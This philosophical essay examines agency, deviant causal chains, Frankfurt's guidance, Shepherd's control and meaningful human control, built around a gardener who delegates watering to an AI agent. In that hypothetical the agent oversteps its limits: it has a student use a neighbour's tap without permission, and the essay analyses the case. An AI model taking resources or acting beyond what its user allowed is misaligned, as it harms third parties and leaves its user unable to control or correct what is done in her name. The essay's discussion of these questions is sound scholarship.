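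David Armstrong proposed that the causal chain must roughly follow the agent's practical reasoning. The gunman had reasoned that the bullet would enter the victim's body, and his plan did not involve pigs. Davidson was unsure whether this requirement would rule out the pig case, and he thought another case defeated it. A climber holding a second man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement they would have justified, but he never chose to let go. The gunman pulled the trigger intentionally, but on Davidson's test the climber performed no action at all. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right kind of causing, and Kelley still used "non-deviantly" as a placeholder for it half a century later. Some philosophers look for the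 missing condition in the agent's guidance of the process as it happens.

Pears made progress on cases like the gunman's by asking whether the route to the result was reliable and whether it matched the agent's plan. A gunman who plans to hit a hidden enemy with a ricochet, and succeeds by great luck, kills him intentionally, but we would add that he was lucky. Pears says the same of a gunman who aims too far left and whose bullet a crosswind carries back to the target. If the noise of a shot that missed gives the victim a fatal heart attack, the route was neither planned nor reliable, and Pears is in real doubt whether to qualify or deny the claim that the gunman killed intentionally.

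A user can bring about an effect intentionally despite being wrong about how the tool produces it. Pears describes a field gun whose shells drift to the right, with a sight that corrects for the drift. A gunner unaware of this believes that he points the gun straight at the target and that the shell flies straight. Both beliefs are false, but he hits the target intentionally, without qualification, because the whole arrangement is dependable. Someone who buys matches from a vending machine may have no picture of the mechanism at all, only a general intention to make it work in whatever way delivers the matches.

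Causal chains that run through a second agent raise a further problem, because they can be reliable and match the plan exactly. In *Holistic Explanation* (1979), Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a person's intention from his brain, decides to go along with it, and stimulates his nerves so that his arm moves exactly as he intended. The person does not seem to have moved his arm himself. Peacocke therefore excluded chains that pass through another person's intentions.

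John Bishop, in *Natural Agency* (1989), thought this excluded too much. If a second person holds the ends of a patient's severed nerve together while the patient lifts a cup, the second person serves only as a component, and the patient surely does the lifting. Under Bishop's own test, if signals about how the movement is going are used to correct it, they must return to the person whose action it is supposed to be, if they return to anyone. A neurophysiologist who watches the arm and adjusts his stimulation has taken over the action, but the person holding the nerve has not. The test applies only to basic actions, so a person can still intentionally get something done through others, for example by booking a plumber.

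### The chain through the four gardens

When the gardener uses a watering can, no second agent comes between the movement of her wrist and the wet soil, and the water gets there in the way she intended. The sprinkler and sensor add steps to this causal chain but change little else. Each time the valve opens, the water is a further effect of her setting the sensor, so she can truly say that she watered the bed all August, although none of the valve's openings is an action of hers. Like the man with the vending machine, she doesn't need to know how the valve works. If the valve jams shut on the first day and a leaking joint keeps the soil damp, she did keep the flowers alive, but by luck, much as the gunman killed by way of the pigs.

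When the neighbour waters the bed, the watering is his action, because he acts freely, knows what he is doing and gets the feedback about the soil. But unlike the stranger with the can of petrol, he acts because she asked him to, and he could be expected to do it, so on Feinberg's view she is among the causes of the flowers' survival. She would be lying if she said "I watered the flowers", and a little generous to herself if she said "I kept them alive while I was away". "I had them watered" is exactly right. If he puts up a shade cloth, which she hadn't thought of, she still brings about the result intentionally, because she meant him to find a way.

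The AI agent might count as part of nature, in Davidson's sense, like the poison after it has left the queen's hand. Everything the software does after the gardener sends her request would then be an effect of her sending it. On this reading she ordered a tap timer without knowing it, just as the man with the light switch alerted a prowler. Alternatively, the software is an agent that comes between her and the timer, as the neighbour would. While the software does what she asked, whether it is an agent matters much less than it might seem. As the neighbour example shows, she is still one of the causes of the result even when a full agent carries out her request in an expectable way.

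Calling the software "a link in the chain" is accurate on either reading, since sensors and neighbours are both links, so the phrase doesn't help us decide between them. The chain may also include people, whichever reading is right. If the software pays the student down the street to water by hand, she does the watering, and her free act comes between the gardener and the wet soil.

The software's status matters more when it does something nobody asked for. Suppose it tells the student to use the tap by the side gate. The tap belongs to the house next door, as a message in the gardener's email makes clear, but the student assumes it is the gardener's. She acts freely but does not know whose water it is, so on Hart and Honoré's principle her act does not break the causal chain. If the software is part of nature, the chain runs back to the gardener, and she took her neighbour's water without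 meaning to. If the software's choice of tap was a free, deliberate and informed act, the chain may stop there. Feinberg would ask how far such a choice was to be expected from this software, and we could try to answer that without first deciding whether the software is an agent. None of these answers yet settles whom to blame.

The gardener can have saved the flowers intentionally even if she did not foresee how the software would do it. She had a general intention for the software to find some way of keeping them alive, and that covers both timers and students. Since the same request might lead to a timer one time and a student another, the reliability Pears asks for has to be reliability in reaching the end, whichever route the software takes. If the software usually succeeds with jobs like this one, she is like the gunner with the good sight. If it sets the timer for twice as long as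 the bed needs, and a split in the hose happens to lose half the water, the two errors cancel out like the bad aim and the crosswind, and we should add that she was lucky. If it sends the timer to the wrong house, and the woman who brings it round notices the wilting flowers and waters them, the gardener's request saved the flowers, but the gardener did not save them intentionally.

Armstrong's proposal is harder to apply here, because the detailed reasoning that the chain should follow is not the gardener's. Her reasoning contained little more than "ask the software, and the flowers will live". If the chain has to match only that, almost any route through the software will qualify, including the one that used the neighbour's tap. But such a match would show only that she intentionally kept the flowers alive. On Davidson's view, sending the request may have been the same action as taking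 the neighbour's water, and it was not intentional under that description.

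## Guiding what a tool does while it works

Once the gardener has sent her request, the chain of causes from her to the flower bed continues whether or not she pays attention to it. For Davidson, her attention would not matter, because whether something is an action depends on how it came about. Harry Frankfurt disagreed in *The problem of action* (1988, first published in 1978). He accepted that actions have causes but denied that any particular kind of causal history is part of what an action is. He thought we should look instead at how a person relates to her movements while she is making them.

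### The driver who leaves the wheel alone

Frankfurt objects to causal theories of action largely because of timing. The beliefs and desires that cause a movement may be gone by the time it starts, so a causal theory allows someone to lose all connection with her body just as she begins to act. Aguilar (2020), in *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance*, connects this gap with deviant causal chains, which depend on it. Frankfurt also thought that causal theories misdescribe how we know that we are acting. On such a theory, a woman sawing a plank could know that she was acting only by working out what had caused her arm to move, not from any awareness of what it was doing.

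Causal theorists can answer part of this. *Frankfurt's Further Objections to Causal Theories of Action* gives the example of an intention to swim the Channel, which keeps the swimmer going until she gives it up and climbs into the boat. An intention can evidently act as a cause throughout an action as well as before it. But in giving this reply, causal theorists concede that what happens during the action matters, which was Frankfurt's main point.

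His own proposal starts with behaviour in general. He calls behaviour purposive when something stands ready to correct it if it goes off course, and when the correction doesn't simply come from whatever caused the disturbance. For example, a gust that pushes a car to the left doesn't explain why the car comes back. Purposive behaviour is a person's action when the readiness to correct it counts as her own guidance.

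A person can guide a tool without ever correcting it. Frankfurt imagines a driver whose car is coasting downhill by gravity alone. The driver likes its speed and direction, so he never touches the controls. Frankfurt says the car still moves under the driver's guidance, because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and could have done so more or less effectively.

This suits tools well, since hardly anyone using a tool pushes at every moment. A cook leaves a sauce to simmer, and a carpenter lets the saw drop under its own weight. Each would notice if something went wrong and could correct it. Frankfurt treats the car and the body alike, as things that a person stands ready to correct. Aguilar thinks they differ, because a person guiding her own action isn't separated from it in space or time, except when the movement is too quick to correct once it has begun. Someone guiding an object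 can always be separated from it, as a driver is when he climbs out of the car. So a tool's user can lose her readiness to intervene, and can lose it gradually.

Alfred Mele tried to explain the driver's coasting with the causal theory. He argued that the driver could not be satisfied with the car's speed without some desire or intention about how the car should move, and that it is natural to say the driver coasts because of that desire. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, replies that Mele has shown only that we may attribute an intention to coast, when he needed to show that nobody could coast intentionally without one. Perhaps the driver intends only to get home, and leaves the car alone because coasting doesn't interfere with that.

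Di Nucci's reply succeeds against a theory that requires an intention with exactly the right content. But a driver who didn't care where the car went would have nothing to correct, since no direction would be wrong. Guidance therefore requires some goal, even if the wish to reach it causes nothing while the car is rolling.

### Actions nobody thinks about

Frankfurt wanted his account to cover creatures that have no intentions. As *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* reconstructs his reasoning, a spider can be active or passive with respect to its own movements, and this is the same contrast we find in people. Since spiders don't have intentions, the contrast can't consist in having them. The doubtful step is the claim that the contrast is the same. Aguilar notes that Frankfurt's scale of guidance runs from a spider spinning a web to a person casting a vote, and those two may have little in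 common.

Much of what people do is also automatic. In Di Nucci's example, a player kicking a ball might lift her leg by twelve centimetres without ever thinking about that distance, yet if asked, she would hardly deny having meant to lift it that far. He takes such cases as a reason to explain action by control rather than by mental states that match each thing we do. He thinks the control has to be passive, because if controlling were itself something we do, we would be explaining action in terms of action.

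In *Agentially Controlled Action*, Di Nucci adds a condition about knowledge to separate intentional actions from the rest. The agent must be able to correct the movement, and we must also be able to expect her to know, or to find out, what she is doing. Someone who rings back an unfamiliar number, and reaches a friend who got that number yesterday, has not intentionally called his friend. But the condition still counts too many actions as intentional. Suppose the gardener means to feed the roses but picks up clearly labelled weedkiller. We can expect her to find out, and she could stop at any moment, yet she isn't poisoning the roses intentionally, and we can't explain why not without mentioning her aim.

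### Being able to step in

Readiness to intervene may not be enough even for unintentional action. *Agentially Controlled Action* argues this using the example of breathing. Most of the time, sensors track carbon dioxide in the blood, the brainstem compares the reading with what the body needs, and the diaphragm and chest muscles adjust. A person can take over whenever she likes, to calm herself or to sigh, and the motor cortex then joins in. If the ability to take over made something an action, even automatic breaths would be actions. The paper concludes that a person controls a movement only when she actually intervenes in it, and it suggests that small interventions happen nearly all the time.

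Frankfurt's theory faces a more serious problem when somebody else supplies the movement. A physiotherapist lifts a patient's arm up and down, holding it loosely enough that the patient could stop her. His ability to stop her doesn't make the lifting his action, even if he wants the arm to go up. Frankfurt objected that causal theories rely on something outside the action itself to distinguish acting from being moved. His own theory is open to the same objection, because a mechanism that merely stands by is also outside the action.

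One of Frankfurt's own thought experiments raises a similar difficulty. Black wants Jones to do something, and will manipulate Jones's brain if Jones is about to decide otherwise. Di Nucci, in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, argues that if Black intervened, Jones would have no guidance over his own body and would be "no more than an instrument in Black's hands". That seems right. But Di Nucci adds that even if Jones goes ahead for his own reasons, the guidance view seems to make Black a participant, because Black could have intervened. It is hard to believe that merely being able to prevent an action makes someone a participant in it.

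Frankfurt said that a theory of action must explain both what guided behaviour is and when the guidance belongs to the agent. When a person's pupils widen in fading light, for example, a process in her body, rather than the person herself, guides them. Frankfurt knew that he had not explained what makes the difference. Aguilar connects this gap with the problem of the absent agent. If we explain guidance by how some part of a person works, the person herself seems to be missing from the explanation. Buehler, in *Guidance of Visual Attention*, looks to empirical psychology for an account of guidance by the individual.

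Tools make the gap more noticeable because a tool can contain its own correcting mechanism. By Frankfurt's definition, a sprinkler controlled by a moisture sensor waters a flower bed under guidance, but the sensor provides most of that guidance. The gardener has some control over the sprinkler because she can turn it off, but that ability isn't what makes the watering hers.

### Control as a rate of success

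In *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd (2021) gives a more exact account of control. He imagines Frankie, a hopeless batter who shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits a home run. Frankie intended to hit a home run and his intention caused him to hit one, but he had no control over it because he could hardly ever do it again. Shepherd proposes that an agent's degree of control over a goal is the rate at which she achieves it across a well-selected set of circumstances, in each of which a plan that includes the goal helps to cause her behaviour.

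The set of cases is well selected if it resembles a good causal model of the agent and her situation. It must be large enough that adding more cases would not change the result much, and it must specify what stays fixed and what varies. Shepherd's darts player, Bill, hits the bullseye in eleven throws out of a hundred, lands within an inch of it in forty-six, and lands within five inches in eighty-two. These figures measure his control at three levels of precision. They would be different if the pub were noisier or his arm were tired, and Shepherd sees no need to average the figures from different circumstances into one.

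Having control is different from exercising it. According to Shepherd, an agent exercises control in carrying out a plan, to a given degree and on a particular occasion, if and only if:

- her behaviour matches the plan, or the relevant part of it, to that degree;
- her behaviour falls within a sufficiently normal range for her across a comprehensive set of circumstances, built around the actual one;
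- it comes about through causal pathways that lead to that degree of match often enough when she takes them; and
- the plan is among the causes of her behaviour.

The middle two conditions rule out Frankie's home run. Shepherd also holds that people who intentionally refrain from doing something have control over the relevant events but need not exercise any. If leaving the wheel alone counts as refraining, the coasting driver has control that he is not exercising, which describes his readiness better than saying that he is guiding the car.

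Shepherd also distinguishes direct from indirect voluntary control. To have voluntary control over a result, a person must succeed often enough when she plans to bring it about, in circumstances where nothing prevents her from forming such a plan or compels her to form it or carry it out. Her control is indirect if she brings the result about by controlling something else that doesn't include it. Otherwise it is direct. The gardener controls her wrist directly and the dampness of the soil indirectly. Shepherd suspects that the distinction matters less than people think. More steps usually mean more chances of failure, but he asks why the number of steps should matter if the control is equally good.

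On this view, a gardener with very reliable software could have more control over whether her flowers survive than a forgetful gardener with a watering can. Kelley, in *A Control Theory of Action*, likewise allows that people can control things through machines and other agents, as long as they use them as means. If a doctor secretly reads a patient's intention to kick and taps his knee, only the doctor controls the kick. If the patient knows about the doctor's habit and relies on it, they both control the kick. Kelley also points out that control doesn't always involve correction along the way, since a frog that shoots its tongue at a fly can't adjust its aim.

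An agent can control a result without controlling everything that leads to it. Shepherd builds on Myles Brand's analysis, in which a plan consists of things to do, the way they depend on one another, and the goals they serve. The gardener's plan goes no further than asking the software, and the software's plan covers the rest. Shepherd says an agent can control only the events that her plan represents as furthering it. So the gardener may control whether the flowers live, but she doesn't control whether a timer or a student keeps them alive.

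A good success rate also doesn't show that anyone is guiding the process on a particular occasion. If the software keeps flower beds alive in nineteen Augusts out of twenty, the gardener has a lot of control in Shepherd's sense. But in the twentieth, she needs a way to find out that things are going wrong.

### From the hand saw to the software

A woman cutting a shelf with a hand saw feels the blade bind, hears the pitch change and sees the cut drift from her pencil line. Within a stroke, she turns her wrist slightly to bring the cut back towards the line. She can detect an error and correct it in time, and she knows which direction is better.

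With cruise control, a driver sets a speed, say sixty miles an hour, and the device compares it with the car's actual speed and adjusts the throttle. The driver still steers. She can tell from the speedometer or the noise of the engine that something is wrong, and when she touches the brake she gets the throttle back in about a second. The device corrects towards sixty, but she corrects towards getting home safely, which may mean forty if there is ice on the bend. A basic cruise control works only the throttle, so the car may go faster than sixty on a steep descent. She is then in the position of Frankfurt's driver, except that she may have stopped watching her speed.

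A gardener who relies on the sensor in the flower bed guides her tool less closely. She can't see how damp the soil is around the roots, and she may be out when the valve opens. She learns about a fault hours or weeks late, from a puddle, a drooping stem or the water bill. To correct it, she changes the reading at which the valve opens, then waits a day or two to see whether that helped. She does know what she is aiming for, because she chose the reading and knows what a healthy bed looks like. While she is at home, she guides the watering, but only loosely. If she goes abroad and can't read the sensor from there, she isn't guiding the watering at all, although the sensor still adjusts it.

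With the AI agent, what she can detect depends on what the software records and whether she reads it. In principle she could see more than she can with the sprinkler, because the software can list every search, email and payment, while the sprinkler's valve keeps no record. But the software can look up the forecast, order a timer and write to a student in less time than she takes to read about the first of these. To spot the mistake about the tap by the side gate, she would also have to remember the message in her own email that says whose tap it is.

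Speed matters more here because some steps are hard to undo. If a saw cut wanders by a millimetre, the next stroke can correct it, but an email reaches the student's inbox as soon as the software sends it. The gardener can make the software wait for her approval before it pays or writes to anyone, which gives her time to correct it. But she would then have to be available all August, and she asked the software to help because she would be away.

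Even with enough time and a full record, she may not know what a correction should aim for. She can see that a cut is wrong when it leaves the pencil line, but she can't judge an order for a tap timer until she knows how it fits with the rest of the plan, and she has no plan of her own for keeping the flowers alive to compare it with. She can still hold the software to the goal she gave it and to limits she would set on any plan, such as spending no more than 200 dollars and not using the neighbours' water. These rule out some steps but don't determine which of the remaining ones would be an improvement.

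She could ask to see a plan before the software starts and check its actions against that plan, though the software would have written it. If the shop then turned out to have no timers and the software hired a student instead, she would have to decide whether it had gone off course or made a sensible correction. With a saw, those two are easy to tell apart. But when the tool chooses the means, a departure from the plan may be the kind of correction she wanted.

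### Stopping it, and judging it afterwards

A user who can't guide a process may still be able to stop it. Some theories of action make stopping central. *Agentially Controlled Action* describes Levy's version, on which a person is acting only if she has the capacity and the opportunity to stop and to continue the movements involved. This is sensible enough for bodily movements, since someone who stops raising her arm is usually no worse off. With a tool, stopping may be the wrong correction. A driver who notices that she is drifting out of her lane should steer, since switching off the engine would make things worse.

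If the gardener halts the software after it has told the student not to come but before it has set the timer, nobody waters the bed. A stop button lets her prevent further steps, but it doesn't let her choose better ones or undo the earlier ones. It is still worth having because she can use it without understanding the plan, as long as she can see that something is badly wrong.

Judging the result requires even less. When the gardener comes home in September, she can see whether the flowers are alive without knowing anything about timers. Over several summers, these judgments can amount to a slow kind of guidance. If she finds the bed waterlogged one year, she can ask for less water the next, correcting the watering from year to year as she would correct a saw cut. Her record of good and bad summers would also be evidence of how much control she has in Shepherd's sense. But what she learns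 in September is too late to help a plant that died on the tenth of August, and she can't tell from a healthy bed that the water came from next door.

### Meaningful human control

Regulators usually classify supervision of automated systems by the human's position. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference paper, describes the three standard arrangements. With a human in the loop, no automated decision takes effect until somebody authorises it. With a human on the loop, somebody watches and intervenes only when necessary. With the human out of the loop, people effectively give up control once they have deployed the system. A gardener is in the loop if she approves each payment, on the loop if she follows the record on her phone, and out of the loop if she has left her phone at home.

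Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different standard in 2018. They wanted to define "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons, and they thought that a person's presence in the loop doesn't guarantee it. Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the reasons that the relevant people would consider morally decisive in the circumstances. Their tracing condition requires that we can trace what the system does to at least one person who understands its capabilities, limits and likely effects.

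Both conditions come from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which uses "guidance" in a different sense from Frankfurt's. In one of their examples, Sally is having a driving lesson in a car with dual controls. She turns right, as her instructor wants, but if she had begun to go anywhere else, he would have taken over and turned the car right himself. Fischer and Ravizza say that Sally has guidance control of the car because she steers it for her own reasons, even though she couldn't have made it go another way. In *The Irrelevance of Counterfactual Intervention*, Fischer (2012) states the general view that moral responsibility doesn't require the "freedom to do otherwise".

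On Frankfurt's account the instructor seems to be guiding the car too, since he is ready to step in. For Fischer and Ravizza, whether Sally guides the car depends on the process that actually produced the turn. That process has to be her own and responsive to reasons, which means roughly that through it she regularly recognises good reasons and can act on them. Di Nucci mentions their theory as one way to develop Frankfurt's idea, though it would mean giving up the claim that readiness to step in is enough for guidance.

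Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this from a process in one person's head to a whole arrangement of people, machines and rules. They called their version of responsiveness to reasons "tracking", and their version of the requirement that the process be the agent's own "tracing". Tracking fits a planning tool better than Frankfurt's account does, because it doesn't require the gardener to follow each step. She would not take a neighbour's water without asking, so software that tracked her reasons would have avoided the tap by the side gate, whatever else it did. Tracing is harder to satisfy, because the developers understand the software in general but don't know about the flower bed, while the gardener knows the bed but may have little idea what the software tends to get wrong.

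A common criticism is that the tracking condition doesn't settle whose reasons count. The gardener wants green flowers, the woman next door wants her water, and the town may want everyone to use less in a drought. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that the morally decisive reasons should take priority, but people disagree about which those are. It is also doubtful that tracking someone's reasons is enough for control. A system could track a person's reasons perfectly while she slept, with nobody able to correct or stop it. We might trust such a system, as we trust a good employee, but trusting something to do what we would want is different from controlling it. The tracing condition doesn't remove this doubt, because a person can understand a system thoroughly and still be unable to intervene.

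Tracking is hard to check, too, since it concerns what the system would do in situations that haven't come up. Shepherd's method suggests testing it by choosing a good range of circumstances and counting how often the system responds properly. We could list most of the circumstances that matter for a moisture sensor, but software that can search, buy things and write to strangers will create new circumstances by its own choices, and those are difficult to list in advance.

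*In the loop, out of sync* tested the narrower question of whether these distinctions match how ordinary people assign blame. This matters for the dispute about responsibility gaps, cases in which nobody seems justly responsible for a harm. Participants read about Astra, an AI system for hospital triage that misclassified a patient, who then died a preventable death. They rated the moral responsibility of Astra, the nurse operating it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it. In the first experiment, with 260 participants, Astra's ratings were nearly the same whether the nurse was in the loop, on the loop or out of it. Ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the board hardly differed between the first two arrangements, but both differed clearly from the third. The difference was very large for the nurse, at more than 1.39 standard deviations.

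The second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied whether the system satisfied the tracking and tracing conditions. This made no detectable difference to the ratings of Astra or the nurse, but when the system failed the conditions, blame shifted towards the IT staff and the board. The paper calls this effect pronounced, but it accounted for only about two per cent of the remaining variation in the ratings of the IT staff and about three per cent for the board.

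The participants treated a nurse who only watches much like one who authorises each decision, similar to how Frankfurt treated a driver who coasts like one who steers. But these are judgements about blame, and someone can deserve blame for a process because she failed to control it. Putting a nurse "on the loop" also doesn't settle whether she had the time and information to catch Astra's mistake.

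## Tools as parts of the body and the mind

Frankfurt's driver is separate from his car and guides it by standing ready to correct it. Some philosophers think that through skilled use a tool can become part of a person, much as her hand is. They may mean part of her body, as when a blind woman's cane works like a very long finger, or part of her mind, as when a forgetful man's notebook contains some of his beliefs. If the claim were true of an AI agent, the gardener who sent off her request and went away would still be working out how to keep the flowers alive, partly with her brain and partly with the software.

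### The hammer and the cane

In *Being and Time* (1927), Martin Heidegger described a carpenter hammering. While the work goes well, the carpenter attends only to the job and isn't aware of the hammer as an object with a certain weight and shape. If the head comes loose, he notices the hammer as an obstacle, and in extreme cases as a mere thing of a certain size. In *The reappearing tool*, Wheeler (2018) calls a tool "transparent" when its user is unaware of it in this way. Transparency doesn't depend on understanding how the tool works. A cyclist may understand her broken bicycle perfectly and still notice it as an obstacle, while few people who type without noticing the keyboard could explain its circuits.

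In 1945, Maurice Merleau-Ponty gave the example of a blind person finding her way with a cane. If she is skilled, she notices the kerb and the lamp post but not the cane. Wheeler compares the cane to her ears, since someone who hears well is aware of the sounds around her but hardly ever of her ears. It is more tempting to count a cane as part of its user than a hammer, because a hammer only changes the world, while a cane also lets her find out what is there.

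Still, Heidegger said the same about the nails and the workbench as about the hammer, and nobody thinks the workbench is part of the carpenter. So transparency can't be enough to make a tool part of its user, and Wheeler knows of no one who openly says it is. Some philosophers do hold that a tool must be transparent to be part of the mind, but Smart, Andrada and Clowes reject this too in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*. They don't think facts about experience can settle whether a tool is part of someone's mind or only a cause of what her mind does.

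Devices that replace one sense with another show more clearly what has to happen before people stop noticing a tool. In work that Paul Bach-y-Rita began, a camera on a blind person's head or shoulder drives an array of vibrators against her back, abdomen or thigh. According to Wheeler, people who control the camera, by moving it or themselves, adapt quickly. They can then judge the number, relative size and position of objects in front of them, and can reach out and pick them up. They normally stop feeling the vibrations. Some can bring the feeling back with an effort, but then they no longer perceive the objects. A user can perceive a cup through the vibrations on her back because they change in a regular way whenever she turns her head.

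### Rakes, grabbers and rods

Neuroscientists have looked for a matching change in the brain. In the 1990s, Atsushi Iriki and colleagues taught macaques to pull in food with a rake and recorded from neurons that respond both to touch on the hand and to things seen near it. After the monkeys had used the rake, some of these neurons also responded to things seen near the rake. The effect faded when a monkey held the rake without using it. Lucilla Cardinali and colleagues found that after using a long mechanical grabber, people reached with their bare hand as if their arm had grown longer. Luke Miller and colleagues found that people holding a rod could tell quite accurately where along its length it had been struck.

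In a review, Nicholas Holmes was sceptical of the idea that tool use stretches the brain's map of the space around the hand. He re-analysed several experiments in which people judged a vibration on the hand while ignoring a distracting light, sometimes near the far end of a tool. The results didn't support a literal stretching, but the effects were small and the experiments had little statistical power. Holmes also doubted that the task could test the idea at all.

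At most, these experiments show how a brain keeps track of what it can reach and feel. A monkey with a rake can reach further, so a brain that registers this is correct. The claim that the rake has become part of the monkey goes further. The rake also has to move when the hand moves, since otherwise the brain would have no regular pattern to learn.

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, made the bolder claim that if we would call a process cognitive when it happened in the head, we should also call it cognitive when it happens outside. They started from the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had worked out that turning a shape through 90 degrees with a button takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. They also found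 that players often press the button to discover whether a shape will fit, and not just to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers concluded that turning a shape to test the fit is part of the player's thinking.

They then applied this to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she remembered the address. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry plays the same role for him as memory does for Inga.

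A common reply is that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, and formed a belief about the street when he read it. Clark and Chalmers answer that we could also say Inga believed only that the address was in her memory. Nobody describes her that way, because the extra step explains nothing, and they think the same is true of Otto, who uses his notebook constantly and without thinking about it.

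They did not think that everything within reach belongs to the mind. They listed four features that make Otto's case clear:

- when the information would be relevant, he rarely acts without consulting the notebook;
- he can get at the information without difficulty;
- he automatically endorses what he finds there;
- he consciously endorsed it at some time in the past, and it is there because he did.

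They were unsure about the last, since a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. Clark, in *Memento's Revenge*, a later defence of the view, kept only the other three. He explained that the user should not normally scrutinise the information, "unlike the opinions of other people". By these standards a book on a shelf at home isn't part of its owner's mind. Nor is Google on a phone, because people don't automatically believe its results. Other people usually fail these tests too, though Clark and Chalmers allowed exceptions, such as a waiter who remembers what a regular customer likes to eat.

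The proposal changes what counts as an action. Looking something up is ordinarily something Otto does, but on this view it is part of how he thinks. Clark and Chalmers also say that Otto himself consists of an organism and outside resources, and that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with her person.

### The pencil and the mathematician

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa ask, "Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4?" They have Clark answer that it was coupled to a mathematician. They accuse him of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to infer that a thing is part of someone's thinking because it interacts closely with her. The nerve cells leading to a muscle interact closely with it but aren't part of it. Aizawa's blog post *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010) repeats an earlier example about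 a thermostat. A heater affects the temperature of the room, and a metal strip in the thermostat expands as the room warms, but the expansion happens only in the strip.

In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, his reply to Adams and Aizawa, Clark argued that it makes no sense to ask whether a pencil or a single neuron is cognitive by itself. He attributed much of the dispute to miscommunication. Aizawa asked whether it was unintelligible to call the left half of the brain cognitive, and pointed out that the original objection concerned processes, not objects.

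The charge of fallacy is fair against anyone who argues from close interaction alone. But Clark and Chalmers also argued that the notebook does the job that memory does for Inga. Adams and Aizawa say that by Clark's reasoning a rock would count as part of your memory if you always carried it, used it often and trusted it. But a rock doesn't do memory's job, such as supplying the address of a museum. The disagreement is about how similar to memory something has to be to count as memory, and Adams and Aizawa offer two tests.

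One test is whether something's meaning depends on convention. The meaning of the marks in Otto's notebook does, but Adams and Aizawa hold that thoughts have content that doesn't. Clark imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words and read them later. We would surely count those pictures as part of a Martian's memory, even though printed words get their meaning from convention. Adams and Aizawa say they never required every part of a cognitive process to have content that is independent of convention, and only rule out processes that contain none. That concession helps Clark, since Otto's brain supplies plenty of such content whenever he reads.

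The other test is about how a process works. For example, people remember the start and end of a list better than the middle, and notebooks don't. Clark thinks a science of the mind could cover very different mechanisms, much as the study of home audio covers speakers and amplifiers. Adams and Aizawa point to the different abilities that result from different mechanisms. They observed that the brain can handle language, recognise faces in varying conditions and drive a car, while DVD players, phones, personal computers and other gadgets can't.

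Software now does all three. This doesn't prove that it works as a brain does, but it removes the evidence they gave for a gap between brains and devices. It is also awkward for Clark, because as a device comes to resemble a thinker more closely, it becomes easier to say that thinking goes on in it but harder to attribute that thinking to the user.

### Who chose the heading

A person's feeling that she is doing something is easier to measure than where her mind ends. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) tested how this feeling changes as an autopilot takes over more of a task. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, with no particular skill at flying, watched an aircraft's progress on a simulator. When the system detected another aircraft on the flight path, either the participant or the system took three further steps.

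| Level of automation | Chooses a new heading | Sets it on the scroll wheel | Presses the button to engage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after detection | participant | participant | participant |
| Decision | system | participant | participant |
| Decision and setting | system | system | participant |
| Full | system | system | system |

A message then appeared after 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds to show whether the change of heading had worked, and participants estimated how long they had waited. The measure relies on intentional binding, the tendency to judge the gap between a voluntary action and its result as shorter than the same gap after an involuntary movement. Psychologists therefore treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger feeling of agency. After nine trials at each level of automation, participants also rated, from 0 to 3, how strongly they felt they had caused the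 manoeuvre.

With each increase in automation, the estimates grew longer and the ratings fell. The level of automation accounted for about 69 per cent of the relevant variation in the estimates and 79 per cent in the ratings. Within individuals, longer estimates went with lower ratings, with an average correlation of −0.84, though each person's correlation was based on only four points. At the shortest delay, the level of automation made no significant difference to the estimates.

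The most telling comparison is between the first two rows of the table, which differ only in who chose the heading. The participant turned the wheel and pressed the button in both, but the change in who chose still weakened the feeling of agency. Berberian and colleagues suggest that choosing between possible actions and planning them may contribute to the feeling, along with seeing that the outcome matches one's intention.

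The study had only thirteen participants, and the results have other possible explanations. The ratings may simply accurately reflect how much the participants had been given to do. Someone who has just worked out a heading may also judge a wait differently for reasons unrelated to agency. With full automation there was no button to press, so participants timed the wait from a light and a sound instead, which makes the last row hard to compare with the others.

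Other experiments had similar results, and some involved another person instead of a machine. The review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes one in which people who coerced others into acting had a weaker sense of agency than when they acted themselves. In another, people's sense of agency grew stronger as they had more options. The gardener wasn't coercing anyone, but like the people giving orders, she had something else carry out the task, and like the participants in the second row, she also let it make the choices.

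Losing this feeling may cause practical problems. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* mentions the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447 as signs that operators may be unable to take over when automation fails. Some researchers count a lost sense of agency among the causes. But a person can have agency without a strong feeling of it. The gardener may feel that she did very little about the flowers and still have saved them intentionally.

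### A notebook that makes plans

The cane, the camera, the rake and the notebook all respond to their users in a regular way. The tip of the cane goes where the hand moves it, and the page shows whatever address Otto wrote there. None of them has a project of its own, meaning something it would keep working towards after the user stopped. Clark and Chalmers didn't need to list the lack of such a project among their conditions, because no notebook could have one.

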